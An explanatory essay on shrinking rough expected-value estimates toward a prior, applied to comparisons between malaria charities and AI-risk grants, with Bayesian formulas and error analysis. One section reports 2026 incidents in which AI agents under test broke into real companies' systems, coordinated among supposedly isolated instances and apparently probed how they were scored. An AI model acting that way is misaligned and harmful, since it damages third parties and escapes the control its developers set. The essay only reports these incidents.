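# Adjusting expected-value estimates for weak evidence: shrinkage, cluster thinking and AI risk charities

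## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

Donors, charity evaluators and grantmakers often compare charities by estimating how much good each dollar does. Some of these estimates rest on randomised trials and years of delivery records, while others come from multiplying a handful of guesses. People have long disagreed about how to treat the guesses. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out one side of the dispute in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He argued that donors should adjust a rough estimate strongly toward what they would have expected beforehand, even if the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. In 2014 he added that an uncertain argument should carry only limited weight in a decision, however large the benefit at stake. Both points applied most strongly to charities working to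 reduce the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI), because the estimates for them are enormous and the evidence is thin.

Suppose a donor has $10 million to give. One option is a malaria programme with a long record. GiveWell (2021), in figures last updated in November 2025, puts the cost of saving a life at about $5,500 through malaria nets and about $4,000 through preventive medicine. At roughly $5,000 per life, the $10 million saves about 2,000 people. The other option is an AI risk charity for which someone has worked out, from a page or so of assumptions, a figure several hundred times as high. If the donor takes both numbers at face value, the AI charity looks far better, and it still looks better after the donor divides its number by ten to be safe. Karnofsky thinks the donor should not take the numbers at face value, and that dividing by ten is the wrong kind of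 correction.

### The terms

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A grant with a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of ten lives. A cost-effectiveness estimate compares that value with the money spent. Even a simple-looking case takes several steps. A malaria net costs about $6 to deliver, but saving a life costs thousands of dollars because most children who receive a net would have survived without it.

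Estimate error is the gap between an estimate and the truth, and it can be far larger than the people using the estimate think. In 2010 Will Crouch (now William MacAskill) of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, argued for recommending the charity Deworm the World. He started from a published figure of $3.40 per disability-adjusted life-year (one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death). About 74% of the charity's spending went on deworming programmes, and Crouch made the deliberately harsh assumption that the other 26% was wasted. This raised the cost to $4.60, still slightly better than the most optimistic figure for a leading tuberculosis treatment, so he concluded that the charity should be recommended without further inquiry into the rest of its spending.

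The following year GiveWell investigated the published figure, and its *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* reported major errors, which the scholars who had produced the estimate confirmed. Giving What We Can itself later gave the corrected cost as about $326, roughly a hundred times the original. Crouch had allowed for the true cost to be about a third higher. One bad calculation doesn't establish how large such errors usually are, but this estimate was widely cited, and GiveWell noted that nobody had caught the mistake in the five years between its publication in 2006 and GiveWell's own check.

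A prior is what one would have expected before seeing the particular estimate, expressed as a probability for each possible value. Toby Ord, a philosopher and founder of Giving What We Can, gave an example in his reply to Karnofsky. If someone scores 150 on an IQ test, we should expect a lower score on a second test, because scores in the population average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, and a score as high as 150 is probably partly due to luck.

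Karnofsky gave the example of choosing between a new restaurant with 3 online reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Anyone who ranks by the average alone must choose the new one, which Karnofsky thought plainly wrong. The arithmetic supports him, since one more 3-star review would lower the new restaurant's average to 4.5, below its rival's, but would lower the older one's only to about 4.74.

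The restaurant example also explains the parenthesis in his title. An unbiased estimate errs upward as often as downward, and the three reviewers may well be unbiased in that sense. But among all the city's restaurants that have three reviews, those with a perfect score will include many that were lucky in their first customers, so a diner who picks from the top of the list should expect some disappointment. Crouch had argued the opposite in a passage that Karnofsky later quoted, saying that for a donor who isn't averse to risk, uncertainty counts against a programme only when it is skewed toward the programme being worse than estimated.

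Karnofsky would call the older restaurant's rating robust. In GiveWell's 2014 post *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, he described robustness as roughly the odds that a view would stay the same if he had more information, more perspectives or more intelligence. He admitted that this definition was loose, but he clearly distinguished robustness from precision, since someone can calculate a number to three decimal places from assumptions that another expert would reject.

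A recent malaria grant shows what robust support can look like. In August 2026, GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* described a $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which GiveWell expects to avert about 67,000 deaths, or roughly one for every $4,100. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* explains that, in addition to the trials, GiveWell's researchers used a national household survey to compare families living near each other on either side of a provincial border, where one side had recently received nets and the other had not. Infections and child deaths were lower after net campaigns. A local firm also interviewed households to check the records of past deliveries.

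Even here, some of the inputs are uncertain. GiveWell estimates that malaria accounts for 56% of the deaths in question but concedes that the data are imprecise. In a tissue-sampling study in similar rural conditions in Sierra Leone, malaria was a cause of about 43% of deaths. If the lower share is right, the number of deaths averted might fall by about a quarter. An error of that size would not reverse a choice between two options that differ by a factor of several hundred, but an error like the deworming one could.

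### The parties

GiveWell publishes research on charities and recommends a few of them, mostly in global health. It preferred charities with strong evidence that they did a lot of good to charities with weak evidence that they did far more. Giving What We Can shared most of GiveWell's aims and some of its favourite causes, but relied more on published cost-effectiveness figures. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked on the dangers of AI that would far exceed human abilities. GiveWell readers kept asking Karnofsky about the institute, and he assessed it at length in 2011 and 2012.

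He took the subject seriously. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit*, a short post from 2010, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. But he didn't think the Institute was a strong opportunity for a donor. Paul Crowley, a reader sympathetic to such charities, disagreed in the comments. He asked how anyone who cares about total well-being could think that even the best charity for people alive today matched one that achieved a fairly small reduction in the risk of human extinction. Crowley added that a donor need not be confident of success, as long as the expected reduction in risk is more than negligible.

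Karnofsky accepted the statement as worded but denied that it followed that "existential risk charities are the best ones to support". He had discussed many proposals and was not convinced that any had a non-negligible expected effect on survival. He also complained that most of the arguments would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposal or the staff. It seems fair to test any argument for a particular charity by whether it depends on such facts. Crowley's argument, as he stated it, fails this test because it supports the cause, and a donor still has to find out whether this organisation does anything for it.

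Both sides kept returning to Pascal's mugging, a problem in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic to harm a vast number of people if you refuse. However small a probability you give to the threat, the stranger can name enough victims that paying has the higher expected value.

Karnofsky used the term more narrowly than many of his readers realised. He meant cases where he had no sense of the probability beyond its seeming very low, and where someone then multiplied it by something huge. He did not object to low probabilities as such, and said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figures. Nick Beckstead, then a philosopher active in Giving What We Can, answered that a person can refuse to name an exact probability and still be sure that it exceeds some floor, such as one in a million, which a donor can then use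 in the calculation. Karnofsky replied that he could not comfortably name a floor for the Institute's success, and that someone who could would rightly reach a different conclusion. On this point, then, they disagreed mainly about the evidence for a particular organisation rather than the arithmetic.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known researcher, rejected the argument that Karnofsky was attacking. When Karnofsky posted *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)* to the discussion site Less Wrong, Yudkowsky commented that he had repeatedly told colleagues to stop arguing from small probabilities of large impacts. He thought smarter-than-human AI had a very large probability of an extremely large impact, and that people could do something about it. Another commenter pointed out that this leaves a question for anyone who thinks the Institute's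 own chance of success is small. Donors give money to change the outcome, and a given charity may have only a tiny chance of doing that even if AI is very likely to matter.

### The informal objections

Karnofsky criticized what he called the explicit expected-value approach, which means writing out an estimate for each option and ranking the options by those estimates, regardless of how reliable each one is. Before presenting any mathematics, he listed ways the approach conflicts with common sense, and he said he trusted these objections more than his formal argument.

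The explicit expected-value approach does not discount an estimate for resting on little evidence. Suppose you can save a drowning child, but doing so would ruin your $1,000 suit. At that moment you make a wild guess that giving $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. Under the explicit approach, you should walk on and donate the money.

Taking expected-value estimates at face value also discourages investigation. Karnofsky imagined a society that puts its resources into controlling the weather because the estimated benefits dwarf everything else. Someone suspects that the effort has no effect. Checking would be costly, and as long as people accept the estimate, any money spent on checking is taken from the best cause they know. Karnofsky thought that people most need sceptical inquiry when, as here, they rate one action far above all others on thin information.

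If donors reward the highest estimate, however weak the evidence for it, charities have a reason to be opaque. A charity does best to announce that it works on the most promising programme and then disclose nothing that might reveal a disappointing result. A mugger, or anyone else, can also exploit these donors by claiming that enough is at stake.

These objections are not equally strong. Economists usually answer the weather case by saying that someone who maximises expected value properly will pay for research whenever the result could change a large decision, as it could when a huge commitment rests on a weakly supported estimate. The drowning child case is persuasive mainly because nobody believes the guess about medical research. If two lives really were the right expectation after considering everything, the choice would look much harder. Both cases count against a donor who accepts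 the headline number without further thought, but perhaps not against expected value itself. The opacity objection seems to me the strongest of the four, because it concerns how charities respond to donors' habits, and a donor can accept it without settling any question in probability theory.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Karnofsky's two posts contain three separate pieces of advice, and a reader can accept one without the others.

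The 2011 post is mostly about shrinkage. A noisy estimate should move toward the prior, and a noisier one should move further. This is a claim about the best estimate given everything the donor knows. After shrinking the estimates, the donor can still pick the option with the highest one.

Limiting the weight of uncertain arguments goes further than shrinking estimates. Karnofsky called this "sandboxing" in 2014 and made it part of what he named cluster thinking. For example, he would give a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising. Past some point, a larger claim gets no extra weight. Shrinking estimates by the usual rules of probability gives no obvious reason to accept such a cap, so the cap needs its own defence.

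Another idea, "regression to normality", is that strange conclusions need stronger support than ordinary ones. Karnofsky described it as only loosely related to the rest. He suggested that one way to model it is to treat "conventional wisdom is correct" as one more perspective to weigh alongside the others.

In 2011 the estimate for an AI risk charity was noisy, the argument behind it was uncertain, and most people found the conclusion bizarre. People probably confuse these three problems because they occurred together in that case, but they can occur separately. A first rough estimate for a new type of malaria net is noisy but not strange. If fear of AI became an ordinary concern of governments, the conclusion would no longer seem strange, but the estimate for any particular grant would be just as noisy.

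### What was Karnofsky criticising?

Ord replied on the GiveWell blog the day after the 2011 post. He agreed that donors should adjust estimates in light of a prior, and said that Giving What We Can had done so informally since before its launch in 2009. But he complained that Karnofsky had conflated the rule of choosing the option with the highest expected value with the method of calculating expected values. Few people in the debate disputed the rule. Karnofsky's real objection was to using unadjusted figures, which are just badly calculated expected values. Several readers on Less Wrong made the same point.

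Ord was right about shrinkage, and Karnofsky endorsed another commenter's statement of much the same point. The restaurant case gives us a reason to think that dinner at the new place will, on average, be worse than its rating suggests, but no reason to prefer a dinner we expect to be worse.

Dario Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's post and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, thought that this reading understated the criticism. He granted that nothing in the post refuted expected value as a goal. He objected to the working method of writing down probabilities and payoffs and multiplying them, and argued that this objection was general even though it was practical, because the calculation is too hard in most real decisions. Promoting the rule of law in a country, for example, brings benefits through small changes in the behaviour of millions of people, and a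 rough judgement that stability is very good may serve better than any formula. He compared the explicit method to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth, which is valid in principle but hopeless in practice.

Amodei's point has a drawback that he and Karnofsky both partly acknowledged. Outsiders can't check an intuition as easily as a formula, and Karnofsky conceded that going with one's gut can be an excuse for believing what one wants to believe. Another participant, Jonah Sinick, added that the true values of charities may differ by many orders of magnitude and that unaided intuition often misses differences that large. Amodei wanted people to keep using the calculations as one input, but he warned that written numbers are seductive and that people tend to forget the caveats once they see the figures.

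Karnofsky doubted that Ord agreed with him as much as Ord supposed, because Giving What We Can still told the public that charities treating certain parasitic diseases were about 100 times as effective as typical health programmes in poor countries. Ord answered that the group quoted raw figures because it had no other computed figures, and that it often told people these were rough. Karnofsky thought this left out the most important quantity, the amount of error to assume in the estimates the group relied on. He asked Giving What We Can to publish the amount it thought reasonable, and why.

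## Writing down the estimate for an AI risk grant and the error in each link

Karnofsky wanted to know how much error Giving What We Can assumed in its figures. For an AI risk charity, nobody can answer that question until someone has written the estimate down. Most people who try use some version of this formula:

cost per life saved = cost of the grant ÷ (probability of catastrophe × share of that probability the grant removes × lives at stake)

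Suppose the donor with $10 million is considering a grant to an AI risk charity. The grant and its numbers are invented, but they will serve for the calculations from here on. The donor thinks there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone, guesses that the grant would remove one thousandth of that chance, and counts the roughly 8 billion people now alive. Then

0.05 × 0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 400,000 expected lives,

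or $25 per life. That looks 200 times as good as the benchmark, the malaria grant at about $5,000 per life.

The "one thousandth" is the share of the extinction risk that the grant would remove. The grant would lower the risk from 5% to 4.995%, so it has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing extinction and otherwise saves nobody.

Many people who work on AI risk would also count everyone who might live in the future, which multiplies the estimate by a number that nobody agrees on. Leaving future people out keeps the comparison with malaria nets fair, and the grant still looks extraordinarily good.

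### What people have published

The best-known early figure comes from Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, in her closing talk at the institute's 2009 summit. The New Atlantis (2009), whose reporter attended and was unimpressed, recorded two of her inputs, a 7% risk and about 7 billion lives. A reader quoted her result from the transcript in a comment under a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011): "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives."

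That is eight lives per dollar, or 12.5 cents a life, which is 40,000 times as good as the malaria benchmark. A 7% chance of losing 7 billion people is 490 million expected deaths. At eight lives per dollar, $10 million would save 80 million people, so if those were the only inputs, a grant of that size would remove about 16% of the risk from AI. One reader of the appeal said that a back-of-the-envelope calculation with such a result is probably wrong. Another thought no credible method could produce even a figure ten times lower.

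Salamon had told her audience not to trust the calculation too much, but she had also said that the bargain seemed robust and might shrink by a factor of ten under a slower kind of AI progress. After a critic brought the figure up again in 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, who by then ran the institute, wrote that he definitely disagreed about the robustness and that the institute did not take official positions on questions like this. Salamon agreed with him. She now put the value of a donation lower than in 2009, "though still high", and would not call any particular calculation robust.

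Some defenders argued that she had estimated the value of AI going well in general, not the value of gifts to the institute. The distinction is fair, but according to The New Atlantis she ended her talk by urging people to fund the institute, so her listeners had good reason to connect the two.

A model from 2011 shows more of its working. A few participants at a workshop on rationality drafted it, and one of them published it as *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*. They assumed that one researcher, picked at random from the whole field, will have the insight that leads to advanced AI, and that humanity survives if that researcher takes safety seriously. They put the risk at 10%, guessed that 100 good papers in the right journals would win over 30% of researchers, and priced each paper at $100,000. Each dollar then lowers the risk by

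0.1 × 0.3 ÷ (100 × 100,000) = 3 in a billion.

With 7 billion people alive, the post gives a little over two lives per dollar. But three in a billion times 7 billion is 21, so the published answer is too low by a factor of ten on the post's own inputs. A commenter clarified that the Singularity Institute did not advocate this model, and said the commenter's own estimates were much less favourable.

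The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research on AI risk and tries to bring more researchers into the field, commissioned more careful models in 2023. These models estimate research years and don't go on to estimate lives saved. The modellers weighted each research year by the researcher's seniority and ability and by the relevance of the topic. For each programme, they estimated how many extra research years it would produce and divided by its cost. The estimate was 4.7 research years per $1 million for the Atlas programme for students, 140 for student groups, and 3,300 for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. For a social event at the same conference, which cost $5,200, it was 29,000.

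In *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), the Center for AI Safety decided against converting research years into a reduction in existential risk. The conversion would have made the results easier to compare with other causes, but it needs strong assumptions about how research turns into safety. The Center also asked readers to let the results support decisions without determining them. That seems right, particularly for the social event. Nobody could spend $10 million on such events at the same rate, since that would yield 290,000 research years in a field that had about 1,100 people in 2025.

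Two people posted estimates in 2026 that end in a number of lives or dollars. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* is by a first-year university student who was choosing a career and used an AI model for much of the calculation. Assuming a 0.75% risk of catastrophe, the student calculated that a new researcher does as much good as someone who gives $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities. That figure counts about 90 billion people, most of them not yet born. Counting only the 8 billion now alive would reduce it to about $450,000 a year.

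The other, *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, gives a cautious estimate of one life saved per year of a researcher's work and a best guess of one life every five minutes.

These are mostly sketches by individuals, and there are few public analyses of particular AI risk charities. A contributor to *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, a forum discussion from 2025 and 2026, suggested that few people have the skill to do such analyses and that criticising colleagues in a small field takes a thick skin. The contributor added that large funders such as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) can show their analyses to their own donors and gain little by publishing them.

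### How likely is the catastrophe?

The student inferred the newest figure, 0.75%, from the AI timelines of a forecasting group called Samotsvety, not from a survey. A commenter on the student's post doubted that the group's January 2026 forecast exists, after finding several articles that wrongly referred to one. The student now advises readers to enter their own numbers.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) used a baseline of 1% for existential risk from AI over the next decade or so and tried values from 0% to 2%. He called this range relatively conservative. He also cited the largest recent survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues (2024), in which researchers who had published at leading AI venues gave a median of 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording.

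In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results were published in 2023, 89 superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) and 80 subject experts estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. After the two groups debated each other, the experts' final estimate was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, the widest disagreement in the tournament.

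We can measure the spread in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). 5% is about 13 times 0.38%, a spread of about 1.1 orders. If those two figures lie roughly one standard deviation either side of the middle, the standard deviation is a little over 0.5 orders, so a typical error is a factor of three or so.

The middle of that range is about 1.4%, so the example's 5% is on the high side. A probability can't exceed 100%, so 5% can be too low by at most a factor of 20, but it can be too high by any factor. Disagreement is only a rough guide to error, because everyone could be wrong in the same direction. The survey and tournament answers also date from before the end of 2023, and a lot has happened in AI since.

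### What share of the risk does a grant remove?

Researchers can't compare places with and without the grant, as they can for malaria nets, because an AI catastrophe would affect the whole world. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review that the charity evaluator SoGive commissioned, considers randomised trials impossible and natural experiments unlikely. It recommends estimating intermediate outputs, such as research produced, and allows expert intuition in moderation. Every published figure for the share of risk removed is therefore a judgement, though some judgements are more structured than others.

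Readers of *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* disagreed about how much its 2011 workshop model overestimated the benefit. Yudkowsky objected that winning over one careless researcher only leaves the next one in line to destroy the world, and that a researcher who cares about safety still has to solve a much harder technical problem. He thought persuading academics would gain a little time at best. Another commenter pointed out that projects willing to cut corners will probably finish first, so picking the decisive researcher at random makes the world look safer than it is. The model's author accepted that it overestimated the benefit, but doubted that the difference was "whole orders of magnitude". Another participant thought the discussion implied a difference of at least two orders of magnitude.

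People also overestimate what a newcomer adds when they divide the whole field's chance of success by the number of people in it. As a reader explained in the comments on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, if 1,000 researchers have some chance of averting disaster, 500 probably have much more than half that chance, so each additional person contributes less than the average. The reader suggested assuming that the risk falls by some percentage each time the total research effort doubles.

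The 2026 student did this, using 5% per doubling and a field total of about 15,000 researcher-years. The same method can check the running example. If a researcher-year costs $100,000, which is a low estimate, $10 million buys 100 of them and adds 0.67% to the total, or just under a hundredth of a doubling. If each doubling removes 10% of the risk, the grant removes about 0.1% of it, which matches the one thousandth in the example. With 5% per doubling and $200,000 per researcher-year, the grant removes about a quarter as much.

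The example's share isn't absurd, but it needs fairly generous assumptions. The student took the percentage per doubling from a forum comment that suggested 5% to 10%, and wrote that nobody had measured it.

Jones asked instead what share of national income a country should spend on reducing the risk. Like the running example, his main calculation counts only people now alive. In his baseline, half of the risk is removable, and a country that spent its whole income for one year would remove half of the removable part. Because he was very unsure of both numbers, his simulations let the removable share range from 0 to 1, and the fraction of it that a year's income would eliminate range from 0 to 0.99. Averaged over all those cases, the best level of spending was still more than 8% of national income.

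That isn't strong support for the $10 million grant. American income is about $29 trillion a year, so Jones's baseline implies that $10 million removes roughly one part in eight million of the risk. The running example assumes one part in a thousand, about 8,000 times as much. With Jones's estimate of effectiveness and the example's other inputs, the grant would save about 48 people, at around $200,000 each. That is far below the roughly $10 million at which American regulators value a life, but about 40 times the cost of saving a life with malaria nets.

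Jones chose his numbers for spending on a national scale. The first few million dollars in a neglected field could well do far more good per dollar, and he didn't claim otherwise. A reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about his paper, asked how much risk a dollar removes, which is what a donor most needs to know. Another reader replied that by the paper's logic the same money would save far more lives in global health.

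*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives a best guess about 24,000 times its cautious figure. A factor of six comes from the years of life at stake. The remaining factor of 4,000 comes from the weak link in the estimate, which is how much the research field reduces the risk, how many people share the credit and how long they take. The calculation has no separate probability of catastrophe, so its "5% reduction" must mean five percentage points. If it meant 5% of a 5% risk, the result would be 20 times smaller.

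Given all this, a standard deviation of one order of magnitude for the share removed is lenient. It means the donor sees about a two-in-three chance that the true share lies between one in 100 and one in 10,000. The running example uses it anyway, because a donor who has studied a particular grant should know more than someone guessing about the whole field.

The lives at stake are much less uncertain. An AI that took control might not kill everyone, and *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives reasons it might spare people and reasons it might kill large numbers of them. The author concedes that weighing these reasons is guesswork. A later catastrophe would also take fewer years of life from people alive today. But these corrections are probably factors of two or three, so they can be left out here.

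### What the formula leaves out

If another funder would have paid for the same work, the grant's real effect is whatever that funder does with the money it saves. The student faced a similar problem with researchers, since someone equally good might have taken the job, and set the researcher's real contribution at 30% of the total. The student called this a judgement call and had found no measurements. Applying 30% to the running example would leave 120,000 expected lives at $83 each.

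The grantee may also be less productive than average, though a share based on the field's total effort assumes that it isn't. Research output is very uneven. The student cites a study of Norwegian universities in which the less productive half of researchers produced about 15% of the work, or 30% of the average per person. If the grantee is at that level and 70% of the money displaces other funding, the two corrections together multiply the estimate by 0.09. It falls to 36,000 lives, at about $280 each, which is still far better than malaria nets but more than ten times worse than the first answer.

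Errors of this kind can also understate the grant's value. In the same study, the most productive fifth of researchers produced half the output, or two and a half times the average per person. An unusually good organisation that no one else would fund might deserve a better figure than the formula gives. A standard deviation of one order of magnitude covers errors in both directions, although the omissions that come to mind most easily would make the grant look worse if they were included.

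The estimate's most awkward omission is the chance that the work increases the risk. One commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* believed that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. The student suggested assuming a 90% chance that the work lowers the risk and a 10% chance that it raises it by the same amount. In the running example, this reduces the expected number of lives saved from 400,000 to 320,000. If the two chances are equal, the expected benefit is zero. Karnofsky also worried that the Singularity Institute's work might increase the risk.

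An error range in orders of magnitude can't include the possibility that a grant does harm, because dividing a positive number by ten never makes it negative. A donor has to ask separately whether the grant is more likely to help than to hurt, and by how much. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* says that some people in the field are probably doing net harm, but notes that everyone seems to disagree about which people.

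### Adding up the errors

Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms, so the errors in a product add up on a log scale. If the errors are independent, their variances add, where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. For the running example:

√(0.5² + 1.0² + 1.0²) = √2.25 = 1.5 orders of magnitude

| Source of error | Value in the example | Standard deviation, in orders of magnitude |
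|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | 5% | 0.5 |
| Share of the risk removed | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| Factors the formula leaves out | no adjustment | 1.0 |
| All three together | $25 per life | 1.5 |

The total is less than 2.5, the sum of the three standard deviations, because independent errors partly cancel. One standard deviation is still a factor of about 32, so the range runs from about 80 cents to $790 per life. The malaria benchmark of $5,000 is 2.3 orders of magnitude above $25, or about one and a half standard deviations. Someone who gives the share removed a standard deviation of 2.0 instead of 1.0 would get a total of 2.3, and the benchmark would then be only one standard deviation away.

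The largest errors account for most of the total. Including an error of 0.3 orders of magnitude in the number of lives at stake would raise the total only from 1.50 to 1.53, so leaving it out was safe.

The assumption that the errors are independent is probably false, because the same person usually guesses all the inputs, and someone who is excited about a charity will tend to guess high on each. When two errors are positively correlated, the total variance grows by twice their correlation times the product of their standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in the share removed and the omitted factors, the total standard deviation rises from 1.5 to 1.8. If all three errors were perfectly correlated, it would be 2.5.

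Facts about the world can have the opposite effect. For example, the risk may be high mainly if making AI safe is very hard, in which case a grant would achieve little. This negative correlation narrows the spread of the estimate, but it also changes the expected value. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In the easy one, the risk is 1% and the grant removes 0.2% of it. In the hard one, the risk is 9% and the grant removes nothing. The average risk is 5% and the average share removed is 0.1%, as in the running example, so multiplying the averages again gives 400,000 lives. But because the grant only helps in the easy situation, where the risk is small, its true expected value is 80,000 lives, at $125 each.

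Health economists routinely deal with correlated inputs. Froolow, a forum writer who models cost-effectiveness for a large pharmaceutical company, recommends giving each input a range of values, repeatedly drawing from all the ranges at once, and looking at the spread of the results. For correlated inputs, the textbook method starts with a table of how the inputs vary together and uses a Cholesky decomposition to turn independent random draws into correlated ones. This works well when someone can supply the table, but for AI risk grants the correlations in it would also be guesses.

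Froolow also separates uncertainty about a number from uncertainty about how the numbers fit together. The 2011 workshop model had a problem of the second kind. Yudkowsky objected that humanity does not survive just because one researcher is careful, and varying the 10% and the 30% a thousand times would not have revealed that error.

### What the events of 2026 change

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), says that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

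Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

These cases are relevant to the probability of catastrophe because they are documented examples, in real networks, of AI systems acting outside the limits their developers set. People used to argue about whether that would ever happen. The cases still fall far short of human extinction, and they don't show that any system wanted power or could have kept it.

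Suppose a donor decides that such incidents are three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of catastrophe from 5% to about 14%, and the cost per life in the running example falls from $25 to about $9, a change of less than half an order of magnitude. The incidents might also settle some of the disagreement about the risk, but even if the donor came to know the probability exactly, the total error would fall only from 1.5 to 1.4 orders of magnitude. Halving the error in the share removed would reduce the total further, to 1.2.

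The incidents offer little evidence about that share. After the attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). The pause shows that a company will sometimes slow down after a scare, but not that a charity's work caused it to. METR's investigation is better evidence for donors, because an outside group examined a serious failure and published what it found. Still, a report is an intermediate output, like a research year. Redwood Research, another outside group, also published a report on the attack, so the public would have had an independent account without METR's. To quantify what METR's report added, a donor would have to know what OpenAI and its competitors did differently because of it.

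## Shrinking the estimate toward a prior

On paper, the AI risk grant saves a life for $25, with an error of about 1.5 orders of magnitude in either direction. Websites that rank products by customer reviews also have to compare solid averages with shaky ones. In his 2011 post for GiveWell, Karnofsky borrowed the solution of the beer-rating site BeerAdvocate, which used this formula:

weighted rating = (v × R + m × C) ÷ (v + m)

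Here v is the number of reviews a beer has, R is their average, C is the average for all beers on the list (then 3.66 out of 5), and m is a constant the site had set at 10. In effect, every beer starts with ten imaginary reviews at the list average, and real reviews gradually outweigh them.

If we apply the beer site's numbers to Karnofsky's two restaurants, the new one scores 3.97 with 3 perfect reviews and the older one scores 4.70 with 200 reviews. The new restaurant would need 35 reviews, all five-star, to move ahead.

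Karnofsky pointed out that the site gave no reason for choosing 10 rather than 1 or 100. He believed it had once used a higher number, and that lowering it had let little-known beers rank above mainstream ones. He found it unclear what a justification would look like, but his formula for charities suggests one.

### The general formula

A cost-effectiveness estimate has no review count, so Amodei worked out the adjustment from two assumptions. The first is that the donor's beliefs about the true value, before seeing the estimate, follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean p and standard deviation s. The second is that the estimate x equals the true value plus an error, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation e.

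To apply Bayes' rule, the donor takes each possible true value t and multiplies its prior probability by the probability of getting the estimate x if t were the truth. For normal distributions, the product is proportional to

exp[ −(t − p)² ÷ 2s² − (x − t)² ÷ 2e² ]

The most probable t is the one that makes this expression largest. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives

(t − p) ÷ s² = (x − t) ÷ e²

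and solving for t gives

adjusted value = (p ÷ s² + x ÷ e²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ e²)

The adjusted estimate is an average of the prior mean and the original estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. The posterior is another normal distribution, so its peak is also its mean. Its variance, 1 ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ e²), is smaller than the variance of either the prior or the error.

For calculations, it is easier to work out the weight on the estimate first:

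w = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

adjusted value = p + w × (x − p)

Karnofsky illustrated this with a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and an estimate of 10. If the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate gets a weight of 0.8 and the adjusted value is 8. A standard deviation of 1 gives an adjusted value of 5, and a standard deviation of 10 gives about 0.1, so the donor's belief barely changes.

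The same formula explains BeerAdvocate's constant, m. The average of v reviews has the variance of a single review divided by v. Putting that into the formula for w gives v ÷ (v + m), where m is the variance among reviews of one beer divided by the variance among the true averages of different beers. Setting m to 10 is right if the first variance is ten times the second, which the site could check against its own data.

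*GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest and water quality interventions* applies the inverse-variance rule to chlorine dispensers at water sources in Kenya. Direct evidence suggests that the dispensers reduce mortality by about 8%, and indirect evidence suggests 3.5%. The direct evidence is noisier, so it gets only a quarter of the weight, and the combined estimate is 4.6%, compared with 5.75% for a plain average. By this reckoning, reporting the 8% alone would overstate the benefit by about 70%.

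### Larger claims and larger errors

Karnofsky used the formula to answer Pascal's mugging. Measure the value of actions in standard deviations of the prior, so that the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone claims that an action is worth X, on so little evidence that the right figure could easily be 0 or 2X. Karnofsky represented this by giving the error a standard deviation of X. The weight on the claim is then 1 ÷ (1 + X²), and

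adjusted value = X ÷ (X² + 1)

A claim of 1 has an adjusted value of 0.5, the highest this formula can give. A claim of 10 is reduced to about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001. The weight on a claim of X falls roughly as 1/X², faster than the claim grows, so naming more victims lowers the adjusted value of a mugger's claim.

The result depends on letting the error grow as fast as the claimed value. Karnofsky held constant the 16% chance that the right value is average or worse. One could object that the prior already treats enormous values as unlikely, so raising the error as well counts the same suspicion twice. Karnofsky's defence was that people use very different methods to estimate the value of different charities, and that the size of a rough estimate is some evidence of how wrong it could be.

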